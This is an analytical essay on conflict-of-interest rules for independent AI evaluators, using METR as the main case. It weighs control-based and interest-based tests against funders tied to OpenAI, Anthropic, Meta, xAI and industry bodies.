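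A developer's nonprofit parent could appoint every director of a grant-making charity and still properly leave the charity out of its accounts. A conflict rule should therefore use the power to appoint the board as its test and treat the accounts as evidence.

### Directors in common

The control view is harder to apply when two organisations share directors but neither can appoint the other's. For example, a developer's directors might set up a charity, join its board as individuals and re-elect one another from then on. Nobody at the developer could order them to serve on that board or remove them from it.

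American rules differ on whether sharing directors amounts to control. In an example from the accounting standards for nonprofits, three of a body's five directors also sit on the board of another organisation. That organisation does not have a majority of the votes unless it can require those three to serve. But under the instructions for Form 990, the annual tax return of US charities, a parent controls a nonprofit if most of the nonprofit's directors are the parent's directors, officers, employees or agents, regardless of who appointed them.

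Laws also differ on whether power that comes from a person's job counts as control. In the FDIC's examples, being president or chief executive of an organisation is enough. The Investment Company Act, as given in OpenJurist's *15 USC 80a2*, excludes power that is "solely the result of an official position".

The tax form's approach seems better for a conflict rule than a test of which organisation has a legal right to direct the other, which is what accountants need to know. An evaluator needs to know whether the people deciding on its next grant also have a duty to the company it is testing, and they have that duty however they got their seats.

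Suppose a charity has eight directors and needs five votes to approve a grant. If seven of them also sit on a developer's board, at least four of the five votes must come from people with a duty to the developer. Recusal can't fix this, because if all seven withdrew from a decision about the developer's evaluator, only one director would remain, too few for a quorum on any normal board of eight. For the evaluator's purposes, the charity and the developer are under common control, even though no document gives either power over the other.

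If only two of the eight directors are shared, they can't approve a grant by themselves or block one that the other six support. If those two recuse themselves, the remaining six can still provide the five votes needed. Recusal therefore works, and there is little reason to exclude the charity altogether.

Two directors who vote together can still decide the outcome when the others disagree. If the other six each voted at random, three or four of them would vote in favour in 35 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 55 percent, and the two shared directors could then decide the result. Real boards don't vote at random and are often unanimous, so the figure is a better guide to how much two allies can do on a divided board than to how often they do it. This potential influence is a good reason to require recusal even when the overlap is too small for control.

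Four shared directors on a board of eight can block any grant, even though they can't approve one on their own, and a test that requires a majority would exclude them. An evaluator would worry about the power to cut off its funding, so a cautious rule would set the threshold at half the board.

It also matters which board the overlap is measured against. If the developer had 20 directors, the seven people it shared with the charity would be a minority of the developer's board and couldn't run the company, but they would still be seven of the eight people who decide on the charity's grants. A rule about funding should therefore measure the overlap as a share of the donor's board.

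### Bodies that several developers run together

The affiliate test misses organisations that several developers run jointly but none controls. The clearest example is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit industry association whose executive director is Chris Meserole. According to the Forum, representatives of its member organisations make up the board that oversees it, and fees from member firms fund it.

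Amazon and Meta joined the four founding companies of the Frontier Model Forum in 2024. If each of the six had one vote and decisions required four votes, no single company could direct the Forum. Under the ordinary affiliate test, it would then count as independent of all six, even though they fund and oversee it.

The Forum probably wouldn't count under the auditors' wider test. A board seat might well give a company significant influence over the Forum. But the Forum would then count only if it was material to that company, and membership fees are unlikely to be material to a company the size of Google.

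The gap could matter because the Forum has helped to pay for research. In 2023 it and its founding companies, with some philanthropic donors, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to support independent work that included model evaluation. An evaluator that refuses developers' money would need to decide whether it could accept a grant from such a fund. The lack of a single controlling company is a weak reason to accept one when developers supply much of the money.

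One fix is to count the developers together. US rules on foreign investment do something similar. Under eCFR's *Control*, control can arise through "formal or informal arrangements to act in concert", so investors can't escape the rules just by dividing their power among themselves. A conflict rule could count an organisation as a developer's affiliate if developers together choose at least half its board or supply most of its money. This would cover the Forum, but not a standards committee where developers held three of 15 seats and paid a small part of the costs.

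Even so, for some kinds of work, joint money probably creates a weaker conflict than one company's money. If an evaluator with a grant from the Forum found a serious flaw in one member's model, the other five might be pleased. They would be much less pleased by a report that the whole industry needed tighter regulation. The Forum says it does not lobby, but its members still share an interest in how safe frontier AI appears. So an evaluator comparing models might reasonably accept the money and disclose it, while a group studying whether to regulate them should not accept it.

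### Controllers who are there to restrain

One objection is that some bodies control a developer in order to restrain it, which is part of the stated purpose of both the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Treating such a body as if it were the company seems to overlook its role as a check on the company. It could also do harm, since a parent worried about its company's safety might be the donor most willing to pay for a harsh evaluation.

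Defenders of the control view reply that conflict rules concern incentives, not motives. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the SEC won't recognise an auditor as independent if a "reasonable investor with knowledge of all relevant facts and circumstances" would doubt the auditor's impartiality. The SEC looks first at whether a relationship creates a "mutual or conflicting interest", and the client's good intentions are not among the other factors it lists. The foreign-investment rule is more explicit and counts the power to control "whether or not exercised".

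There are sound reasons to ignore a parent's motives. An evaluator can verify the parent's powers from its bylaws but can't verify what its directors intend, and new directors could inherit the same powers with different aims. A parent whose job is to keep a company safe also has its own reputation to protect, because a finding that the company has been reckless is also a finding that the parent failed to prevent it.

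The reply is strongest when the parent also owns a large share of the company, because then it would lose money as well as reputation. It is weaker for trustees who can appoint directors but own no stock. Their reputations are still at stake, as regulators' are when a bank they supervise collapses, but a good evaluation wouldn't make them richer.

The objection does support a milder consequence for some payments. A parent that wants its own company rigorously examined could openly hire an evaluator whose rules allow it to charge for its work, much as an audit committee hires an auditor. The contract could fix the fee in advance and let the evaluator publish whatever it found. A renewable grant toward the evaluator's general budget lacks these protections, even if the parent sincerely wants to restrain the company.

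## The control test applied to foundations, trusts and founders

The OpenAI Foundation is the easiest of the disputed donors to classify under the control view. In October 2025, after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned its business into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public mission as well as shareholders' returns. The nonprofit parent took the name OpenAI Foundation. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time.

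This power comes from Class N shares, which only the foundation holds. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell itself or, with some exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors. The foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N shares. These rights don't depend on the size of the foundation's stake, which was 26 percent when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held slightly more but appoints no directors.

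The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand changes to a model or halt its release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. So if METR concluded that OpenAI should have held a model back, it would be criticising a release that its donor's committee could have stopped.

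### Two boards with nearly the same members

When OpenAI's restructuring closed, its foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. With that much overlap, recusal can't work. The eighth director, Zico Kolter, is a Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Adam D'Angelo and Paul Nakasone, who also sit on the safety committee, are company directors, according to Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026).

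OpenAI describes all eight except its chief executive, Sam Altman, as independent directors. In corporate governance, "independent" usually means independent of the company's management. An independent director of OpenAI Group still owes duties to that company, so an evaluator can't infer much from the label about whether the foundation is independent of it.

Both attorneys general asked for slightly more separation within a year, by late October 2026. Delaware required at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, to hold no seat on the company's board. California required the second to be an existing foundation director, so OpenAI could not comply by recruiting someone new. In July, OpenAI named two bank executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to its "boards", according to Dina's *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). If both joined both boards and nobody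 left, the foundation would have ten directors. Eight would still sit on both boards after the second director gave up the company seat, and if those eight recused themselves, two people would be left to run the charity.

Under California's memorandum, the company must also provide the foundation with employees and services free of charge when the foundation reasonably needs them, and the foundation's board makes the final decision on what is reasonable. If a company researcher on loan to the foundation chose METR's proposal, the grant might break METR's rule against gifts directed by company employees, even under the narrow view.

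### From $7.6 million to $1 billion

OpenAI's nonprofit gave away little in the years before the restructuring. WTOP News reported that its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, and that it made about $7.6 million in grants in 2024. According to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), the 2024 grants included two for AI safety, $1 million to a safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for "superalignment" research.

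Superalignment was the name of a research team at OpenAI. Meridian was the first administrator of the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund, so the $1 million was probably OpenAI's contribution to that industry fund. In both cases the charity seems to have paid for something most people would have credited to the company.

The foundation's giving has since grown quickly. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for 208 nonprofits, including dance companies and news organisations. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final decisions, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025). Altman, an employee of a frontier AI company, therefore helped choose the recipients unless he stood aside.

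A second round in October 2026 gave $50 million to 163 nonprofits, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026). The foundation has also announced $100 million for work on Alzheimer's and other diseases and $250 million for work on AI's economic effects. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) announced more than $125 million in further funding for scientific datasets. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). It has pledged $25 billion in all for health and AI resilience, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year, but has set no deadline.

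Grants for model evaluation would come from the AI resilience programme, which Wojciech Zaremba leads. He worked at OpenAI for more than a decade before moving from its research side to the foundation in March 2026, according to the newsletter Sources. In June his programme was finalising more than $130 million in grants for biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on children. If the money were split evenly among these four areas, model safety would get about $32 million, roughly three times what the Frontier Model Forum's fund announced in 2023. Any evaluator that tests OpenAI's models would be wise to settle its policy on accepting these grants before it is offered one.

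### What a bad report could cost the foundation

The foundation's 26 percent stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when the whole company was valued at $500 billion. If a damning evaluation cut the company's value by 10 percent, the foundation would lose about $13 billion. The table compares that loss with the foundation's yearly giving.

| Yearly giving | Amount | Years of giving that $13 billion would cover |
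|---|---|---|
| Grants made in 2024 | $7.6 million | About 1,700 |
| Grants made in 2025 | $41 million | About 320 |
| Planned for 2026 | $1 billion | 13 |
| 5 percent of $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 2 |

The last row is roughly what the law would require of a private foundation. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so it has no minimum payout, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) explains.

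A single evaluation is unlikely to wipe out a tenth of OpenAI's value, but a much smaller loss would be enough to create the incentive. A fall of 0.8 percent would cost the foundation as much as a year of grants at the 2026 rate. Or suppose a critical report had a one-in-twenty chance of lowering the company's value by 1 percent, perhaps by delaying a launch. The expected loss to the foundation would be 0.05 × 0.01 × $130 billion = $65 million, more than it gave away in 2025.

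The stake has also grown. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025. Of that, $140.2 billion was equity and $26.8 billion was rights to further shares. These rights are probably the warrant that the foundation received in the restructuring, which will give it additional shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The higher the price goes beyond that point, the more shares the foundation gets, so the warrant gives it a particular interest in extreme growth.

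These sums belong to the institution, not to its directors. Altman holds no equity in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy. As an owner with a 15-year horizon, the foundation also has good reason to want a private warning about dangerous flaws before release, since a serious accident could cost far more than a delayed launch. It has much less reason to welcome a critical public report afterward, which is what outsiders need.

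In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to go public. A listing would make it easier for the foundation to sell shares and spread its wealth, as Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of nonprofits, wants. Selling would weaken the foundation's financial incentive but not its control, which depends on its Class N shares. Even if the foundation sold all its other shares, a strict control rule would still exclude its money. The exclusion would then be harder to defend, although directors who sat on both boards would still have duties to the company.

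### A controlling charity, or a controlled one

Many critics doubt that the foundation really controls OpenAI. Orson Aguilar, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked The Chronicle of Philanthropy whether the foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

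An earlier nonprofit board fired Altman in November 2023, which counts against Weissman's argument but doesn't quite settle it. Although the board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, it couldn't make the dismissal last. Altman returned within days, with the help of Microsoft and a staff revolt, and D'Angelo is the only member of that board who still serves.

OpenAI argues that its charity and its business share a mission, and that nonprofit control keeps the mission first. *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), by board chair Bret Taylor, adds that the company's success will pay for the foundation's philanthropy. Some opponents of OpenAI's restructuring plans also agree that control is valuable. Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit expert at UCLA's law school, called the nonprofit's position "priceless" in April 2025, when OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control, according to the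 newsletter Obsolete. After the final deal, former employee Page Hedley, who had helped to organise the opposition, saw "silver linings" in the committee's power to halt deployments and the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions (Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*).

The foundation counts as an affiliate whether it controls OpenAI, as Taylor says, or OpenAI's leaders control it, as the critics say, because the affiliate test covers control in both directions. OpenAI would also struggle to argue both that the foundation truly governs the company and that the foundation's grants have nothing to do with the company.

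The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, over the Hugging Face break-in, also groups the foundation with OpenAI Group, naming both as defendants and referring to both as "OpenAI". This is only weak evidence that the two are one organisation in practice, because plaintiffs often sue a parent along with its subsidiary.

The dispute matters more for how the rule should treat the foundation. A fixed-fee contract might be acceptable if the foundation restrains the company, but if the foundation is an arm of the company, the same contract amounts to OpenAI paying for its own review. There is little evidence yet on how the foundation treats grantees that criticise OpenAI. PICO California, a member of Eyes on OpenAI, received $450,000 and reported no unusual restrictions on its advocacy. However, it planned to keep urging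 the foundation to give more money away, which is unlikely to antagonise a donor much.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors through a single Class T share that carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trustees may not directly hold company stock. The trustees choose their own successors, and the trust agreement is not public, according to a pseudonymous post (loops' *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026)).

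The trust controls Anthropic under any test based on power. Its votes make Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's listing rules, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. For now this has little effect on evaluators, because the trust makes no grants. If it hired an evaluator to help it judge the directors it had appointed, the payment would be among the least worrying kinds of affiliated money, at least if Anthropic did not supply the budget.

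Anthropic's seven co-founders own a separate company, Founder LLC. Its single Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four could presumably outvote the other three. A conflict rule should count both the trust and Founder LLC, because each can decide matters that the other can't.

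In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also committed 5 percent of its shares to its own giving arm, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval. Its board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters expected for the stock market listing, the initial 5 percent would be worth $75 billion.

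Anthropic wholly owns the fund, a limited liability company, so the fund is plainly an affiliate. A strict version of the narrow view would still let METR take the fund's grants, though probably few defenders of that view would want this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund. Independent trustees might justify treating the fund more leniently, but it would still be a subsidiary.

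### A founder's own foundation

Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their wealth, so evaluators may soon receive offers from foundations that individual founders control. Suppose Jack Clark, one of the founders, set up such a foundation. He has one of seven votes in Founder LLC and can't direct Anthropic alone, so an ordinary affiliate test would not cover his foundation.

Dario Amodei has the same single vote but is also the chief executive. Under the FDIC's examples, that job amounts to control, so his foundation and Anthropic would be under common control. The same would be true of a foundation belonging to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Under the Investment Company Act's definition, their jobs would not count toward control. Yet the founders' financial interests are almost identical. At the end of September 2026, Dario Amodei held about 245 million shares and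 Clark about 242 million.

One solution is to treat the seven founders as a group, since they use their 50.1 percent together. The rule would then need to cover any foundation controlled by a member of a controlling group. Otherwise it still wouldn't cover Clark's foundation, because the group as a whole doesn't control it. If all seven founders ran one foundation together, the rule wouldn't need this addition, because the same people would control both organisations.

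### Charities with the same controller as a developer

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and Meta are a simple example of common control. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes in Meta, which trains frontier models, and he and Priscilla Chan control the initiative. The initiative therefore counts as Meta's affiliate even though Meta doesn't own it. Most of its money goes to biomedical research, where the tie to Meta rarely matters, but it would matter if the initiative offered to fund an evaluation of Meta's models or a competitor's.

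The Musk Foundation is harder to classify. Elon Musk founded the AI company xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX acquired in February 2026. According to JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), the foundation has about $16 billion in assets and three directors: Musk, Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, and Matilda Simon. Musk has one of the three votes if only his seat counts, or two if Birchall's also counts because he is Musk's employee, in the spirit of the US charity tax form. The second count is surely more realistic.

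The foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, more than three-quarters of it to another nonprofit that Musk had founded to run schools. It also gave $15.3 million to two organisations in Memphis, where xAI has its Colossus data centre. One of them was a hospital charity, and the money may have had nothing to do with xAI. Still, a company with a huge data centre benefits from local goodwill, and a charity under the same controller can build that goodwill without the company spending anything.

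Google.org is an easier case because it is Google's own philanthropic arm. Its grants come from the company that trains Gemini, so even the narrow view covers them. If Google moved the same budget into a separate charity and appointed the board, only the control view would still cover the grants.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation

A foundation that controls a company and also funds research in its field is a familiar arrangement in Denmark. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns a holding company that has a little over a quarter of the shares in the drug maker Novo Nordisk but about three-quarters of the votes. The foundation is also a major funder of medical research. Critics of OpenAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Danish foundation, unlike OpenAI's, has a fully independent board and makes large, predictable grants.

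The comparison of the boards makes Novo Nordisk look slightly more independent of its foundation than it is. In late 2025, the company's independent directors stepped down after a disagreement with the foundation. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of the company, then became the company's chair as well. One person leading both boards is still very different from seven shared directors out of eight. But the episode shows that a foundation with a minority of the shares can remake a company's board if it has most of the votes.

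Researchers generally disclose the Novo Nordisk Foundation's grants instead of refusing them. For example, the University of Copenhagen has a metabolic research centre that works on obesity and diabetes, which Novo Nordisk's best-known drugs treat. Its papers commonly describe it as an independent research centre partly funded by an unrestricted donation from the foundation. That wording identifies the donor but leaves out that the donor controls a drug company. Readers can guess the connection from the foundation's name, as they could with the OpenAI Foundation. This would be harder with the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose name doesn't mention Meta, so a useful disclosure has to name the company as well as the donor.

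## The interest view: shareholders, staff and donors count too

None of the tests for control covers a passive investor, even one with billions of dollars in a developer. Supporters of the interest view would cover such investors because they think a conflict comes from what people stand to gain or lose. People's power over a company can be a poor guide to their stake in it. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect most of the company's board but may not directly hold its stock. An outside investor with 1 percent of the shares may have no say in choosing the board, but would lose almost $100 million if a critical report lowered the share price by 1 percent from Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion.

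A control rule would treat the trustees as part of Anthropic and the investor as an outsider, but the investor seems more likely than the trustees to welcome a lenient evaluation.

Under the interest view, a rule could cover a former employee who kept shares, an executive's husband, or a charity whose endowment includes the developer's stock. Apollo Research already applies this reasoning to its own staff in its recusal rule.

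### What METR accepts and refuses

METR used to take some money from people who work at AI companies. In an earlier fundraising post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as employees' gifts stayed below half of its funding. METR cited these gifts as an example of its own conflicting incentives.

The limits amounted to a lenient materiality test. Employees of the companies METR tested could have supplied 49 percent of its money, while under benchmarks in other kinds of auditing, 10 or 15 percent from a single client counts as a threat. Each company's staff would have supplied about 12 percent if the gifts had been split equally among the staff of four companies, but the share would have been far above those benchmarks if nearly all the gifts had come from one company's staff.

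METR now refuses all gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR's *Why donate?* directs most donors to the website Every.org, which passes their gifts on in batches, so to enforce the rule somebody has to check the names or trust that donors have read the notice.

The refusal could cost METR a lot of money, because it now turns away potential donors who understand its work unusually well and may soon be very rich. In the earlier post, METR explained that it competes with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits its hiring. For the moment it has other donors. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* put its new commitments at $71 million over six months.

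On the interest view, the donation rule is wrong to depend on employment rather than financial interest. It bars a junior engineer at Google with hardly any stock from giving METR $500, but its published wording wouldn't stop a much larger gift from someone who left Anthropic last month with $50 million in shares.

Under its separate conflict policy for assessments of companies, METR tries to mitigate conflicts and promises to disclose any that remain in its reports. According to Protos, the policy says METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". This is only an aim, and it leaves room for judgement about which funders are independent. METR also uses companies' free tokens for its general research and engineering, so losing them would disrupt more than its evaluations.

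### Job talks, old employers and relatives

Staff can have a stake in a developer without owning any of it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, for missing many of these ties. One question on the AEF-1 checklist is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the developer a week ago, or who hopes to be hired there, can truthfully answer no.

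METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic. The checklist accurately but unhelpfully recorded no simultaneous employment. METR did disclose the talks to readers, which is how Bak-Coleman learned of them. He also found that METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, credits a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, although the checklist doesn't show the earlier job.

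Scientific journals commonly look further back. *PNAS*, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the 48 months before they submit a paper. A time limit alone isn't enough for shares, because someone who left a developer five years ago may still have most of their savings in it, while someone who left last year may have sold everything.

In Bak-Coleman's invented example, a father invests in his children's AI company. The son gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation group with money from the father's charity. No specific item on the checklist would cover the sister's shares or the father's investment. A control test might not cover the father either, if he owned only a minority of the company.

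A stake in a competitor matters too, because it could bias an assessor against the company under test. An investor in Anthropic, for example, might prefer a harsh report on OpenAI. Anthropic itself invested in the research company Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its outside assessors. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it, but wouldn't bar the assessment on that ground. The announcements don't establish that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and a small shareholding may make no difference to its work. Even so, an interest rule that covered only interests in the company under test would not cover this stake.

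### Coefficient Giving and the Moskovitz shares

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple also invested in Anthropic.

In autumn 2026 Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged that this investment tied Anthropic to favourable safety reviews from METR. His post drew nearly 5 million views. Protos reported the allegation without checking it, and the known facts support much less than Bass claimed.

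Forbes had reported that the couple moved an Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025. Protos quotes Moskovitz as saying, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit." He presumably meant Good Ventures, which is legally separate from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient, so this transfer does not show that Coefficient owns part of Anthropic.

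The link to METR is also weaker than alleged. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on METR's current list of supporters, though an indirect connection is still possible because the list includes pooled funds and ends with "many others".

Despite the legal separation, organisations that take Coefficient grants financed by Good Ventures are still funded by a foundation that may gain when Anthropic does well. How much it may gain is uncertain. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing showed $10.1 billion in assets and didn't name Anthropic among its private holdings. Forbes estimated the donated stake at $500 million in November 2025 and later put it at no more than 0.8 percent of the company, or at most about $7.7 billion at the May 2026 valuation.

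If Good Ventures holds these shares on top of the $10.1 billion, Anthropic makes up about 5 percent of its assets at the lower figure and about 43 percent at the higher one. Whether 5 percent is material is debatable, but few people would call 43 percent immaterial. The gap comes partly from Anthropic's rising price and partly from uncertainty about the number of shares. Good Ventures could settle the question by publishing the percentage.

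Donors can also have personal ties to developers. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. The grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then an OpenAI researcher. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Karnofsky married Daniela and now works at Anthropic too. Another Open Philanthropy grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024.

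Most of these roles have ended, and former colleagues don't control Coefficient's grants just because they once worked there. Open Philanthropy's policy on its employees' personal investments also listed companies whose stock they couldn't trade. That policy dealt with what the grant-makers owned themselves, but the larger financial interest may belong to the foundation whose money they give away.

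### Jaan Tallinn and other early investors

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations METR lists among its sources of support. The fund's reviewers recommend grants, and Tallinn and other donors pay for them. Naming only the fund as METR's donor therefore leaves out the person whose interests matter.

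Tallinn's giving has not simply followed Anthropic's valuation. For several years, he publicly pledged to give at least 20,000 times the year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $19.9 million in 2022. His grantees in those years had more reason to worry about a crash in cryptocurrency prices than about Anthropic doing badly. But Tallinn could still have had a large interest in Anthropic's success, because a donor's yearly giving need not depend on everything the donor owns.

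Anthropic's announcement of the 2021 round also named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Schmidt and his wife founded Schmidt Sciences, another of METR's funders. METR also thanks people from Jane Street, a trading firm that bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt crypto exchange FTX in 2024.

Some of these investors may have since sold their stakes, and a Jane Street employee doesn't necessarily own any of the firm's investment. Nobody has shown that any of these donors tried to soften a METR report. Still, METR may be accepting support from people with far more money in Anthropic or Google than the employees whose gifts it refuses. Under a consistent interest rule, METR would ask all of them what they own.

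### What Anthropic's share sale changes

Until recently, much of the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees existed only on paper. In February 2026 the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. A stock market listing would let many more people sell or donate their shares, once any temporary ban on sales ends.

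Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each held about 1.8 percent of the company, which would put the pledged shares at about 10 percent of it (7 × 0.8 × 1.8). Transformer valued these shares at $37.8 billion in early 2026, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its history. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected for the listing, a 10 percent stake would be worth about $150 billion, though new shares may have reduced the founders' percentage since the estimate.

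Fortune reported in October that the founders could donate their shares without losing their joint vote. Their financial interest could therefore shrink greatly while their control stayed the same.

Employees will have large sums to give too. Anthropic has offered to match their donations. For early employees, the match is three to one on up to half their equity, and for later employees it is one to one on up to a quarter. An early employee with $10 million in equity could pledge $5 million, and the company would add $15 million. The matching money would count as developer money even under the narrow view, because it comes from the company itself.

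Many donors will probably use donor-advised funds. A donor gives shares to a charity that runs such a fund, usually gets a tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants later. The charity legally owns the money, so a rule about gifts "from employees" might not cover the grants. METR's phrase "at the direction of" seems to cover grants an employee recommends, but it would no longer apply once the employee left the company.

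Much of the money is likely to go to AI safety. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find where charitable money does the most good, has long treated AI risk as a priority. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in early 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab.

Charities can have a stake in this money before they receive any. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, wrote about his personal giving and reasoned that his donations would be worth more if he made them before an expected surge in Anthropic donations. SecureBio has since started reviewing part of Anthropic's risk reports, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. There is no evidence that hopes of donations have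 affected that review. But an evaluator that expects to raise money from Anthropic's staff has a reason to want the listing to go well, even though it may have no grant to disclose yet. METR's refusal protects it from this incentive.

### Money that a donor has already given away

Moskovitz's point about "no personal benefit" is a good answer to the charge that he would profit from a favourable report, because he can't spend the gains on himself if the shares belong to a foundation. But his point doesn't show that the interest has gone, because the foundation will have more to give away if the share price rises.

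A donor's remaining financial interest depends on the stage of the gift. A founder who has only pledged shares still owns them. Once the shares are in a foundation or a donor-advised fund, the donor can't take them back, but future grants still depend on the share price. If the foundation sells the shares and buys government bonds, that link ends. The donor might still own other shares in the company or work for it.

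An altruistic donor may even care more about the share price than a selfish one would. Suppose a founder has $27 billion in shares and has pledged 80 percent to charity. A 1 percent fall in the price costs the charities $216 million and the founder $54 million. The founder's life would hardly change, but a sincere altruist would care about the research or medicine the charities could have paid for.

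Giving up one's own shares removes only part of this motive. An Anthropic employee who wants more money for AI safety will still hope that colleagues' pledged shares rise, and those are worth far more than one person's holding. An outside donor who supports the same causes has the same reason to want those shares to rise.

One reply is that an altruist also cares about the harm a dangerous model could do. If METR found a serious flaw, a donor who had pledged everything to AI safety ought to want it published, even if the share price fell. This is a real difference from a selfish donor, but I expect it to matter most when the danger is obvious. Evaluators more often have to decide whether ambiguous test results justify a warning. In those cases, a donor can sincerely believe that the risk is small and that the money will do more good than a warning would, and having a worthy use for the money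 might make that easier to believe.

Another reply is that equity influences people much less than living and working among others who believe in the company. That may well be true for employees, but it is a reason to worry about social pressure as well as money, and people can sell their shares far more easily than they can replace their friends.

Some people find a warning more credible when it comes from someone whose shares would fall because of it, which is sensible. But if an evaluator reported good news, readers would want to know whether its donors stood to gain. A conflict rule has to work before anyone knows which kind of report the evaluator will write.

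### Looking through a grant

Evaluators can estimate how much of their budget rests on a developer's shares by tracing the money back to the funder's assets. Suppose a foundation has 30 percent of its assets in one developer and supplies 40 percent of an evaluator's budget. The look-through share is

0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

or 12 percent. If another funder supplied 20 percent of the budget and had 10 percent of its assets in the same developer, it would add 0.10 × 0.20 = 2 percentage points, making 14 percent in all.

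The figure is most useful for estimating what a fall in the share price could do. If the developer's shares lost half their value, the foundation would lose 15 percent of its assets. If it then cut all its grants in proportion, the evaluator would lose 0.15 × 0.40 = 6 percent of its budget. This estimate is still rough, because many foundations could avoid such a cut by spending from their other assets.

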